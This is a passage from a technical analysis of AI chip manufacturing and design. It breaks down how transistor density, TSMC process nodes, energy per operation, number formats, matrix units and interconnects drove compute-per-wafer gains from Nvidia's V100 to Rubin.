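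### What Nvidia's chips achieved

We can test the node claims against finished accelerators, since their transistor counts and die areas are public or nearly so. Nvidia's specifications give the transistor counts for the first three chips below. Nvidia says Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two dies of about the maximum size, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each die at around 800 mm².

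| Chip | Year | TSMC process | Transistors (billions) | Die area (mm²) | Millions of transistors per mm² | Growth per year since the previous chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 21.1 | 815 | 26 | – |
| A100 | 2020 | N7 | 54.2 | 826 | 66 | 36% |
| H100 | 2022 | 4N | 80 | 814 | 98 | 22% |
| B200 | 2024 | 4NP | 208 | about 1,600 | 130 | 15% |
| Rubin | 2026 | N3P | 336 | about 1,600 | 210 | 27% |

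From 2017 to 2020, transistor density doubled about every 2.2 years. From 2020 to 2026 it grew by 21% a year, doubling every 3.6 years. Growth was faster in the first period because Nvidia moved from a refined 16 nm process to N7, which TSMC claims has three times the logic density of 16 nm.

Since 2020, the density of Nvidia's chips has followed the optimistic logic figures more closely than the cautious mixed-chip ones. It rose by a factor of 3.2 from the A100 to Rubin. TSMC's claimed logic gains for N5 and N3E multiply to 2.9. *TSMC 3nm now in volume production 2nm coming in 2025* (Converge Digest, 2023) reports that N3P adds another 4% in chip density, which brings the total to 3.0. The mixed-chip gains, including the estimate for N5, multiply to only 1.9.

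Some of the extra density came from design. The B200 is 32% denser than the H100, although both use processes from the 5 nm family. AnandTech lists only a 6% gain in logic density for N4P, an improved member of that family, over N5. AMD also reports gains from design. For its MI355X accelerator, it doubled the matrix arithmetic of each processing block while keeping the total area the same, according to Ahmad and colleagues. Most of the added density came from the move from N5 to N3P, but AMD also designed its own standard cells, placed them more tightly and connected them with two extra wiring layers.

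Transistor counts can also be misleading, because adding cache raises a chip's transistor density without adding any arithmetic. At 32 megabits per mm² and six transistors per bit, an N5 memory block contains about 190 million transistors per mm², nearly twice the H100's average. The B200's dense FP8 performance per mm² rose 16%, half as much as its transistor density, so many of the added transistors did something other than 8-bit arithmetic.

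The Rubin density figure may be too high. Nvidia has reportedly moved some input-output circuits onto chiplets, which are small separate dies in the same package, and valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2* counts their transistors in the total of 336 billion. If the chiplets held a tenth of that total, the main dies would have about 189 million transistors per mm² instead of 210 million. Density growth since the B200 would fall from 27% to 21% a year, but the rate since 2017 would only fall from 26% to 25%.

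### Are density gains running out?

James argued in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that the FinFET, a transistor that carries current through thin vertical fins, had reached fundamental limits at 3 nm. Gates could not get shorter without losing control of the current, and designers had already cut some transistors to a single fin. Several rearrangements of the standard cell had also brought one-time gains.

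Later evidence fits that account. The hardware retrospective *The pace of progress, 4 years later* found that the densest chips then available were only about 35% denser than Apple's M1 of 2020, and that the industry's roadmap had delayed wires with an 8 nm half-pitch from 2028 to 2033. *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) said that improvements in scaling, power and cost had "slowed to a crawl", even as demand for chips soared.

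But the roadmap also gives a more hopeful explanation for the delay, which is that better cell designs and packaging have made finer wires less urgent. Backside power delivery is the clearest example. In a conventional chip, power and signal wires share the space above the transistors. A16 supplies power from underneath, which leaves the space above free for signal wires. TSMC (2024) claims that A16 achieves up to 1.10 times the chip density of N2P for data-centre products. The company measured a similar gain on an Arm processor core, according to VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026).

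N2 also replaces fins with nanosheets, thin horizontal layers of silicon with the gate wrapped around them. Designers can vary the width of a sheet, while a FinFET's width can change only by a whole fin. TSMC lets them mix short cells, which save area and power, with tall cells, which run faster. A14 will extend this approach but also have tighter metal pitches, according to Rajendiran (2026) in *The Shift to System-Level AI Drives Next-Generation Silicon*, so conventional shrinking has slowed but not stopped.

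TSMC's figures suggest that density is still rising, but slowly. N3E made a mixed chip about 1.3 times as dense after roughly three years, or 9% a year. N2 made it about 1.15 times as dense again after two and a half more, or 6% a year. Nvidia's 21% a year since 2020 is much higher, partly because of denser layouts and a changing mix of circuits. A forecaster who extends that rate assumes that designers can keep finding such improvements.

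When EUV tools limit production, the number of EUV exposures a node needs matters as well as its density. If a process became 10% denser but needed 10% more EUV exposures, each tool would support fewer wafers and produce the same number of transistors. The original N3 process exposed some layers to EUV light more than once. James reports that N3E went back to one exposure for some of them, giving up part of the density gain. Koch and Patel (2025) report in *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory, CFET* that N2 saved several EUV masks by using a new single-exposure method on one of its densest wiring layers.

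### The rising cost of a transistor

For decades, each new node made transistors cheaper as well as smaller, but that has stopped. Patel and Ahmad (2022) argued in *N3 & N3E Process Technology & Cost Detailed* that "shrinking finally costs more". Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, dates the change later, after N3E. In his model, manufacturing a billion transistors on a large AI die costs about $5.40 on N5 and about $11 on A16. He is more confident that the cost is rising than he is of the exact figures, and gives a range for A16 from the high single digits to the low teens.

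The N5 figure looks reasonable. Epoch AI estimates that the two processor dies in a B200, which are made on a closely related process, cost $900, or about $4.30 per billion transistors.

Wafer prices explain much of the increase. Reports in early 2025 said TSMC would charge $30,000 for an N2 wafer, compared with less than $20,000 for a 3 nm one. At those prices, an N2 wafer would cost at least 1.5 times as much for 1.15 times the density, so each transistor would cost at least 30% more. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, doubted the $30,000 figure and expected high-volume customers to pay less. But if yields stayed the same, any wafer price rise above 15% would still make each transistor more expensive.

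AI companies can absorb this because processor dies account for a small part of the price they pay for a chip. Doubling the cost of the B200's dies would add $900, or 14%, to its production cost, which Epoch AI estimates at about $6,400. Bajarin puts gross margins on AI chips at about 75%, which implies a selling price of around four times the production cost. The extra $900 would be 3 or 4% of that price.

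Cost matters even less when buyers can't get more wafers. Suppose a new process doubles the price of a wafer and yields 1.3 times as much compute per wafer. A company with a fixed budget and an unlimited supply of wafers would get more compute by staying on the old process. But if its wafer supply is fixed, it gets 30% more compute by switching, and will do so if the extra compute is worth more than the increase in price.

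Makers of flash memory already face this choice. Wong and colleagues report that these manufacturers lack the factory space to expand, so they can raise output only by upgrading existing production lines. SK Hynix's newest process stores 44% more data per wafer than its predecessor, so the upgrade is clearly worthwhile despite the extra manufacturing steps. If leading-edge wafers became plentiful again, cost per transistor would matter again, and AI companies could buy more wafers on older processes, provided they had enough electricity to run the less efficient chips.

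## Separating the gain from lower energy per operation

Denser transistors give a wafer more computing power only if the chips made from it can get rid of the heat. Almost all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, so cooling limits a chip's speed just as its transistor count does. A watt is one joule per second, which gives a second way to calculate compute per wafer:

**FLOP/s per wafer = watts drawn by the wafer's dies × FLOP per joule**

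The watts are the power the finished chips draw at full load in a data centre. The roughly 35 working H100s from one wafer are rated at 700 W each, or 24.5 kilowatts in total. At 1.41 trillion dense 16-bit operations per joule, they deliver the same 35 petaFLOP/s as before. A gain in density can raise that throughput only if each operation takes less energy or the data centre removes more heat.

### Switching energy and Dennard scaling

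The gate of a transistor stores charge, like a small capacitor. To switch the transistor on, a circuit charges the gate and the wire leading to it up to the supply voltage, V. If their combined capacitance is C, the power supply delivers CV² joules. Half becomes heat during charging, and the other half when the circuit discharges the gate. Each switch therefore dissipates ½CV², and a full on-off cycle dissipates CV². Because this energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, lowering the voltage by 10% saves 19% of the energy.

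In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) calculate a gate capacitance of about 64 attofarads (64 × 10⁻¹⁸ farads) for a current transistor. Charging and discharging that gate once at 0.7 volts uses about 31 attojoules. An H100 at its rated power and peak speed uses 0.71 picojoules (0.71 × 10⁻¹² joules) per 16-bit operation, or about 23,000 times as much. A multiplier contains thousands of transistors, and the wires, memory and control circuits around it also use energy.

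The same paper puts the energy of a whole AI system at 10 to 100 picojoules per operation, which looks too high for recent chips. Even if an H100 ran at 40% of its peak and accounted for only 40% of its data centre's power, the total would be about 4.4 picojoules per operation.

For decades, smaller transistors did not make chips hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. If a new process shrinks every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, to 0.7 of the old value, capacitance falls to 0.7 and voltage squared to 0.49, so the switching energy falls to 0.34. The smaller transistor can also switch 1.43 times as often, which brings its power to 0.49 of the old value. Its area also falls to 0.49, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors, each 1.43 times as fast, without better cooling.

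This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended in the mid-2000s because voltage stopped falling. A transistor has to turn on at a threshold well below the supply voltage, but lowering that threshold by a tenth of a volt makes the transistor leak roughly ten times as much current when it is off. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that if each of the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked ten billionths of an amp at 0.65 volts, the chip would use 520 W before doing any work. Real processors leak far less, under 2% of their energy in one 2014 measurement that the paper cites, but they would leak much more if the threshold were much lower.

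With voltage fixed, the same shrink reduces switching energy only to 0.7, because only the capacitance falls. Twice as many transistors at an unchanged clock speed then produce 1.43 times as much heat per square millimetre. If the old chip was already at its cooling limit, the gain at a constant clock speed is:

**gain in FLOP/s per mm² = the smaller of (density gain) and (gain in heat removal ÷ relative energy per operation)**

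In this example density rises by a factor of 2.04, but with the same cooling the chip can use only a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43. To use the rest, the data centre would have to remove 43% more heat from each square millimetre.

### TSMC's claimed power reductions

TSMC describes each new node as offering either more speed at the same power or less power at the same speed. For A14, it cites up to 15% more speed or up to 30% less power than N2. A designer can take part of each, but not both in full. The power reduction at equal speed is the better guide to energy per operation, because the circuit performs the same number of operations per second.

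The table below multiplies the remaining power by the density gain to give the heat per square millimetre of a die filled with the denser circuits. The N7, N2P and A16 figures come from TSMC's website, and the N5 figures come from a 2019 abstract on TSMC's *Logic* page. TSMC (2021) described N4P as 22% more power-efficient than N5, which could mean 18% or 22% less power. The 3 nm figures come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update*, except N3E's logic density, which comes from TSMC. The A14 range comes from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*.

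| Step | Power reduction at equal speed | Density gain | Heat per mm² at equal speed | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N16 to N7 | 55% | 3× (logic) | 1.35× | TSMC |
| N7 to N5 | 30% | 1.84× (logic) | 1.29× | TSMC |
| N5 to N4P | 18–22% | 1.06× | 0.83–0.87× | TSMC |
| N5 to N3E | 34% | 1.6× (logic) | 1.06× | Tom's Hardware; TSMC |
| N3E to N3P | 5–10% | 1.04× (mixed chip) | 0.94–0.99× | Tom's Hardware |
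| N3E to N2P | 36% | 1.2× (logic) | 0.77× | TSMC |
| N2P to A16 | 15–20% | up to 1.10× (mixed chip) | 0.88–0.94× | TSMC |
| N2 to A14 | 25–30% | 1.23× (logic) | 0.86–0.92× | Tom's Hardware |

At N7 and N5, the heat per square millimetre of a fully packed die rose by about 30%, so designers needed better cooling to use every extra transistor. The increase almost vanished at N3E, and from N2 onwards the heat falls, because power reductions have stayed large while density gains have shrunk. If TSMC's claims hold for large AI chips, a designer moving from N3E to N2P can run all the added logic at the old clock speed and still have thermal room to raise it. Density would then limit compute per wafer more than heat would.

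That assumption may well not hold, because foundries derive these ratios from test circuits and often state them as maximums. A large accelerator also spends much of its energy on memory and long wires, which gain less from a new node.

Together, the reductions for N5, N3E and N2P cut power to 30% of N7's, a 3.4-fold gain in work per joule. N7 entered volume production in 2018 and N2P in 2026, so TSMC's processes alone improved efficiency by about 16% a year. For the end of the decade, TSMC promises 8 to 10% less power from N2U, a refinement of N2P due in 2028, but gives no power figure for A13. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC has not released numbers for A12, the successor to A16, either.

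### Watts per wafer from the V100 to Rubin

Nvidia's specifications rate the V100 at 300 W, the A100 at 400 W, the H100 at 700 W and the B200 at 1,000 W. Rubin's power is less certain. Industry reports give 1,800 W for an efficient mode and 2,300 W for a full-power mode.

These ratings cover the whole module, including the HBM, and so do the power figures in the table. The table divides each package's power equally among its dies. It uses the central yields from the H100 calculation for every chip, which gives about 35 working dies per wafer for the first three chips and 36 for the B200 and Rubin, whose dies are slightly smaller.

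| Chip | Watts per die | Watts per mm² | Kilowatts per wafer | 16-bit teraFLOP per joule | 16-bit petaFLOP/s per wafer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V100 (2017) | 300 | 0.37 | 10.5 | 0.42 | 4.4 |
| A100 (2020) | 400 | 0.48 | 14 | 0.78 | 10.9 |
| H100 (2022) | 700 | 0.86 | 24.5 | 1.41 | 34.6 |
| B200 (2024) | 500 | 0.63 | 18 | 2.25 | 40.5 |
| Rubin (2026) | 900–1,150 | 1.1–1.4 | 32–41 | 1.7–2.2 | 72 |

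Between the V100 and the H100, compute per wafer rose by a factor of 7.9, with power per wafer rising by a factor of 2.3 and work per joule by a factor of 3.4. Because these factors multiply, a fair way to divide the growth between them is by their logarithms, which attributes 59% to more work per joule and 41% to higher power.

Blackwell broke this pattern: power per wafer fell by about a quarter, while work per joule rose by 60%. Power per wafer fell because the B200 package, though it draws more power than an H100, spreads that power over two dies, so each square millimetre draws less. From the V100 to the B200, higher work per joule accounts for 76% of the growth in computing power per wafer.

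Rubin reversed this again. Nvidia lists about 4,000 teraFLOP/s of dense 16-bit performance per package, 1.8 times the B200's 2,250, but the reported power rises by at least as much. On this measure, higher power accounts for all of the gain in compute per wafer since Blackwell, and for 40 to 49% of the gain since the V100. In FP8, Rubin's listed performance is about 3.9 times the B200's, so it does roughly 1.7 to 2.2 times as much work per joule. The 16-bit result may also understate Rubin's efficiency, since each chip has one power rating for all formats and may draw less than its limit in 16-bit work.

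Liquid cooling mattered mainly at the end of this period. Air can cool servers with the H100 or the 1,000 W B200, but Nvidia designed its Rubin racks entirely for liquid cooling. In such systems, coolant flows through metal plates that absorb the heat, then passes the heat to a stream of water that releases it outdoors (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*).

Each extra watt adds less computing speed than the last, because a higher clock speed usually needs a higher voltage. The version of the B200 in Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB200 systems draws up to 1,200 W and reaches 2,500 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, so 20% more power gives 11% more speed. The PCIe version of the H100 has a limit of 350 W and a peak of 756 teraFLOP/s, while the SXM version uses twice the power for 31% more speed. The PCIe version therefore delivers 2.2 teraFLOP per joule and the SXM version 1.4,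 although they contain the same die. The PCIe version may slow down under sustained load, which would narrow the gap. Still, efficiency depends partly on how much power the owner runs the chip at, and a buyer short of wafers has good reason to use more power to get more computing from each chip.

The power ratings also include memory, which makes the split less clear. Ho and colleagues give about 5 picojoules per bit as a typical energy for reading DRAM. At that rate, the V100's memory would use 36 W at full bandwidth, or 12% of the GPU's power rating. The H100's would use 134 W (19%) and the B200's 320 W (32%). The B200 figure is probably too high because newer HBM needs less energy per bit. If these estimates were right, the dies alone would have become 7.0 times as efficient between the V100 and the B200, compared with 5.4 times for the whole package.

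GPUs account for about 40% of the power used in AI data centres, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The rest goes to other server parts, networking, cooling and power conversion. At that share, a wafer of H100s would need around 61 kilowatts of site capacity. Chips that do more work per joule let the same site deliver more FLOP/s, so computing can grow even when the power supply is capped at a fixed number of gigawatts.

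### The trend in FLOP per joule

Epoch AI's latest figures for efficiency growth in leading chips are inconsistent. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, gives a gain of roughly 40% a year and a doubling time of about 2.7 years. Growth of 40% a year would double efficiency in 2.1 years, while a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year.

The 40% figure comes from Rahman (2024), *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, which gives a matching doubling time of two years. Its dataset now covers over 180 accelerators, with performance figures taken from manufacturers' datasheets. The 2.7 years may come from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older analysis that found a doubling time of 2.7 years for GPUs in general and 3.0 years for those used in machine learning. Epoch AI gives no confidence interval for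 the 40%. In its own example, the B200 of 2024 does three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which works out to 32% a year.

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) examined 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful AI supercomputers when they started running between 2019 and 2025. They divided each system's peak 16-bit FLOP/s by the peak power of the whole facility, which they estimated where the owner had not reported it. Efficiency grew by a factor of 1.34 a year (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43). Nearly all of the gain came from newer chips. Better cooling and power conversion contributed little because those losses were already small.

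Growth of about a third a year therefore describes the period to 2025 better than 40% does, although 40% lies within the interval. Nvidia's chips in the table above improved by 27% a year from the V100 to the B200. Projecting any of these rates forward assumes that the gains will not run out soon. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023 before reaching physical limits.

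Gains are much larger when the number format changes too. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, estimated that AI hardware became 1,250 times as efficient between 2012 and 2024, a gain of 81% a year. He credited the move from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers and said the gains had not come from smaller transistors.

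For a fixed format, that understates the role of the manufacturing process. TSMC's claimed improvements from N16 to N4P combine to give about four times as much work per joule. The B200 is 5.4 times as efficient as the V100 at 16-bit operations, and the two chips use close relatives of those processes. The comparison is rough because the chips run at different clock speeds, but better transistors could explain most of that gain. Dally also considered shorter numbers and more complex instructions "largely mined out" as sources of improvement. If so, future efficiency gains will depend more on the process than past gains did.

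### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

Ho and colleagues collected typical energy figures for current chips. A 16-bit floating-point operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, sending one bit across a chip takes 0.6, and reading one bit from DRAM takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 80 picojoules, as much energy as about 530 operations.

AI chips are practical only because they use each number many times after fetching it. At these energies, the 137 billion operations needed to multiply two 4,096-row matrices use 21 millijoules. Reading both matrices once and writing the result once adds only 4 millijoules. But when a model generates text for a single user, it mostly multiplies matrices by single columns of numbers, as Mamaluy and colleagues explain. Each number from memory is then used in just two operations, and fetching it takes over 250 times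 as much energy as the arithmetic. Operators reduce the fetching energy per request by processing many users' requests together.

At the National Academies workshop, Vivienne Sze of MIT said data movement dominates AI's energy use, while Dally said that better communication had left computation as the main use of energy. They may disagree partly because they define data movement differently, since computation includes moving data over short wires inside the chip. If those wires count as data movement, the H100's rating supports Sze's view, because the arithmetic itself, at 0.15 picojoules, would account for only about a fifth of the 0.71 picojoules the chip uses per operation.

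The energy used to move data also falls more slowly, because shrinking transistors doesn't shorten the distance across a die. The energy needed to send a signal along a wire depends on the wire's capacitance, which is about 2 picofarads per centimetre and, according to Ho and colleagues, has barely changed in one or two decades. One centimetre of wire has as much capacitance as 31,000 of the gates that Mamaluy and colleagues simulated. Making the wire thinner reduces its capacitance slightly but raises its resistance more, so signals slow down. Better insulation between wires could reduce capacitance at most fourfold, and the best insulators are often too brittle to survive manufacturing.

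Designers have more success reducing how many bits move and how far they travel. FP4 numbers have a quarter as many bits to move as 16-bit ones, and placing HBM beside the processor shortens the distance to memory. Between chips, light can replace electrical signals, which need more energy the farther they travel. TSMC says that moving the optical converter from a plug-in module on the circuit board into the chip's package doubles its power efficiency.

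## Separating the gain from accelerator design

Accelerator design determines how much of a die's silicon and energy goes into useful arithmetic. Two dies of the same size and process can differ greatly in speed, because a processor also uses transistors and energy to fetch instructions and to move and store numbers. Nvidia made very large design gains between 2012 and 2022, mostly by adding matrix units and adopting shorter number formats. Gains at a fixed number format have since slowed.

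### Matrix units

Before a processor can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and read the numbers from storage on the die. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, put the energy of these steps at 30 picojoules, using figures for an old 45 nm process. With 16-bit numbers, the multiplication and addition that follow take only 1.5 picojoules. A matrix instruction starts many multiplications at once for the same 30 picojoules:

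| Instruction | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead (picojoules) | Arithmetic's share of the energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 | 30 | 5% |
| 16-bit dot product of four pairs | 6 | 30 | 17% |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 | 30 | 79% |
| 8-bit integer matrix multiplication | 160 | 30 | 84% |

Matrix units also use each number several times after reading it. Multiplying two 4 × 4 blocks takes 64 multiplications but only 32 inputs. Multiplying two 8 × 8 blocks takes 512 multiplications and 128 inputs. Doubling the block width therefore doubles the number of multiplications per input, so each multiplier needs less wiring to supply it.

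Nvidia introduced these units, which it calls tensor cores, in the V100. Dally lists 125 trillion operations per second for that chip and 21.2 trillion for its predecessor, the P100, a gain of 5.9 times. The P100 used a similar process, and its die was about three-quarters the size of the V100's, so throughput per square millimetre rose roughly 4.4 times, with little of that gain due to the process.

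Matrix units cannot give another gain of that size. Once arithmetic takes 79 to 84% of an instruction's energy, removing all the remaining overhead would yield at most 1.2 to 1.3 times as much arithmetic per joule.

### Shorter numbers

Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes 16 single-digit products, one for each pair of digits. A multiplier circuit works similarly, with a small cell for each pair of bits, so its area grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. For floating-point numbers, the area depends mostly on the length of the significand, which holds the number's digits. The exponent, which sets the number's scale, needs only an adder.

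Dally's areas for 45 nm circuits fit this rule well. A 32-bit floating-point multiplier covers 7,700 square micrometres and a 16-bit one 1,640, a ratio of 4.7. Their significands have 24 and 11 bits, and (24 ÷ 11)² is 4.8. Integer adders grow only in proportion to their width. A 32-bit adder is 3.8 times as large as an 8-bit one, while a 32-bit integer multiplier is 12.4 times as large as its 8-bit equivalent.

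A whole chip gains much less than its multipliers do:

| Format | Significand bits | Bit products per multiplication | Dense teraFLOP/s per B200 die |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 | 1,125 |
| FP8 (the version with the longer significand) | 4 | 16 | 2,250 |
| FP4 | 2 | 4 | 4,500 |

From FP16 to FP4, the number of bit products falls by a factor of 30, but throughput rises only fourfold. The chip still has to deliver every input bit to the multipliers, and it has to keep running totals as long numbers whatever the input format. Halving the length of the inputs lets the same wires carry twice as many, so each halving usually doubles peak throughput.

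### Sparsity and the share of the die used for arithmetic

Nvidia has supported structured sparsity for a model's weights since the A100, but *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) says that "nobody used it", because developers had to prune and retrain their models. Rubin can apply the same two-in-four pattern without retraining to activations, the intermediate results a model calculates as it runs. In the attention step, which scores the relevance of earlier text, the chip can discard half the scores. Nvidia has published no data on how much this reduces accuracy, so it would be premature to count the doubling as usable compute.

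Designers can also give more of the die to arithmetic. A full H100 die needs about 295,000 16-bit multipliers to reach its peak rate. At the areas Dally gives for 45 nm, they would cover 484 mm². TSMC's claimed gains in logic density from 16 nm to 5 nm would alone shrink that to 88 mm², or 11% of the die. The steps from 45 nm to 16 nm would shrink it further, so the multipliers themselves occupy less than about a tenth of the chip.

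An experimental Nvidia accelerator gives an idea of the upper limit on performance per unit area. It performs 512 8-bit multiply-adds per clock cycle on 0.153 mm² of TSMC's 5 nm silicon, at up to 1.76 GHz. That is 11.8 trillion operations per second per square millimetre, nearly five times the H100's 2.4 trillion. A full-size accelerator can't come close because it also needs memory interfaces, large caches and links to other chips. Giving more of that area to multipliers would raise its peak performance, but it would spend more time waiting for data.

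### Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's gains

In 2023, Dally estimated that the performance of a single Nvidia chip had risen about 1,000-fold in ten years and divided the gain into four factors. He updated the estimate in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), after Nvidia announced the B200. Both versions start from the K20X of 2012, which performed 3.94 trillion 32-bit operations per second.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
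| --- | --- | --- |
| Number format | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions, including matrix units | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Structured sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Die size | not listed | 2× |
| Product of the factors | 1,000× | 4,800× |
| Ratio of the chips' listed peaks | 1,015× | 5,076× |

These are gains per packaged chip, and the amount of silicon per chip grew. The K20X had a die of about 560 mm², so about 93 would fit on a wafer, compared with 60 H100s or 31 pairs of B200 dies. If yields were equal, the gain per wafer over the K20X would be about 650-fold for the H100 and 1,700-fold for the B200. Dividing the B200's per-chip gain by Dally's factor for die size would give about 2,500, which is too high because that factor accounts for the B200's second die but not for each die being larger than the K20X's. Without sparsity, the gains per wafer fall to about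 330-fold and 850-fold.

The factor for number formats is debatable. A 16-fold gain for the move from 32 to 8 bits fits the rule that a multiplier's area grows with the square of its bit width, but the later move from 8 to 4 bits adds only a factor of 2. If every halving counted as a factor of 2, as it does in the H100's specifications, the first gain would be 4-fold, not 16-fold. The remaining factor of 4 would then be attributed to larger matrix units and the transistors needed to build them.

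The process factor is probably too low for the same reason. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, attributes a factor of only 2.5 in the total gain to the moves from 28 nm to 5 nm. But transistor density rose by a factor of 3.8 just between the V100 and the H100, which cover half of that period and have dies of almost the same size. Dense 16-bit throughput per die rose by a factor of 7.9, so throughput per transistor rose by a factor of only 2.1. At the V100's density, a die the size of the H100's would hold about 21 billion transistors instead of 80 billion. If its throughput fell in proportion, it would reach about 260 teraFLOP/s instead of 989.

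Extra transistors help little if the designer has no good use for them. If Nvidia had filled the H100 with circuits for single multiplications, overhead would have consumed most of its power. Process and design improvements depend on each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them. But a forecaster who wants to know what happens if density stops improving should count all the throughput that needed extra transistors. That makes the process factor closer to 3.8 in five years than to 2.5 in ten.

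Rubin is a recent example of this dependence. Ibarra and colleagues report that its matrix units have twice the FP8 and FP4 throughput of Blackwell's, largely because each instruction handles blocks twice as deep. This design gain also depended on Nvidia's move to a 3 nm process, which had room for the additional circuits.

### Hopper to Blackwell, with almost no change of process

The H100 and B200 allow a cleaner test, because both use processes from TSMC's 5 nm family. The table halves the B200's figures, since each package has two dies.

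| Per die | H100 | B200 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors (billions) | 80 | 104 | 1.30 |
| Dense 16-bit teraFLOP/s | 989 | 1,125 | 1.14 |
| Dense FP8 teraFLOP/s | 1,979 | 2,250 | 1.14 |
| Dense teraFLOP/s in the shortest format | 1,979 (FP8) | 4,500 (FP4) | 2.27 |
| HBM bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.4 | 4.0 | 1.18 |
| NVLink bandwidth to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 | 1.00 |
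| Rated power (watts) | 700 | 500 | 0.71 |

In a fixed number format, two years of design work raised throughput per die by 14%, or 16% per square millimetre, but throughput per transistor fell by about 13%. Some of the added transistors went into FP4 circuits and the 10-terabyte-per-second link between the two dies. Nvidia also used part of the improvement to reduce power. Even at the higher power limit of GB200 systems, a B200 die uses 14% less power than an H100 and delivers 26% more throughput. A fair estimate of the fixed-format gain is therefore 14 to 26% per die over two years, or 7 to 12% a year.

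Patel objects to comparing newer chips by their 16-bit speed, but for this pair the FP8 ratio is the same. Some of the gain comes from a slightly better process, so the design gain is a little smaller than these figures suggest. The comparison also covers only one generation, and Nvidia could have used the transistors differently.

The move to FP4 raises the gain from 14% to 127%. Dally's chart is consistent with this split. It lists 4,000 trillion operations per second for the H100 and 20,000 trillion for the B200, a fivefold rise. The second die accounts for a factor of two and FP4 for another factor of two, which leaves a factor of 1.25 for everything else.

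### Peak throughput and the speed of real models

Peak FLOP/s does not measure how well a chip serves a real language model. Language models generate text in tokens (words or pieces of words). Processing many users' requests together raises a chip's total output but makes each user wait longer for every token. In one test in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. The ratio between two chips' total output therefore depends on the speed per user chosen for the comparison.

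Patel compares Hopper and Blackwell running the large models DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens per second per user. He puts Blackwell's advantage at roughly 20 times, far more than the 2.3-fold difference in peak FP8 performance per package. Lower-precision number formats explain little of the gap, because these models use mostly 8-bit numbers. He attributes it mainly to communication between chips, since such large models run on many of them. DeepSeek's service, for example, spread one copy of its model over 160 GPUs.

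Both models are mixtures of experts. Many of their layers contain a large number of sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Operators place the experts on different GPUs, so at each of these layers every GPU has to send tokens to the others. Nvidia's fast NVLink connections join 8 GPUs in a Hopper server and 72 in a Blackwell NVL72 rack. In the rack, each GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, about nine times as much as over the ordinary network between servers.

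Larger groups also reduce memory traffic. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, which has about 670 billion parameters. If 32 GPUs share one copy of the model, each holds about 21 billion parameters. If only 8 share it, each holds about 84 billion and has to read up to four times as much from HBM at every step.

Their benchmark found gaps even larger than 20. At 116 tokens per second per user, racks of GB300s, an improved Blackwell chip, delivered up to 100 times the H100's output per GPU when the GB300 used FP4 and the H100 used FP8. With FP8 on both, the largest gap was 65 times. A later FP8 comparison from SemiAnalysis gives lower figures for DeepSeek R1:

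| Speed for each user (tokens per second) | GB300 output per package (tokens per second) | H100 output per package (tokens per second) | Ratio per package | Ratio per die |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 8,703 | 739 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| 71 | 7,167 | 281 | 25.5 | 12.8 |
| 97 | 5,528 | 154 | 35.8 | 17.9 |

These ratios are approximate because some systems use separate groups of chips to read prompts and to generate text, and the benchmark then divides output by the number of chips in only one group. The ratio per die matters more for wafer supply, and it is about 10, half of Patel's 20.

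SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares two Blackwell systems whose processor dies are practically identical. It reports that at 125 tokens per second per user, a GPU in a 72-GPU rack produces 4.4 times as many tokens as one in an 8-GPU server, so most of that gain came from connecting the dies better. At 25 tokens per second per user the two systems cost about the same per token, and at 250 the 8-GPU server is slightly ahead.

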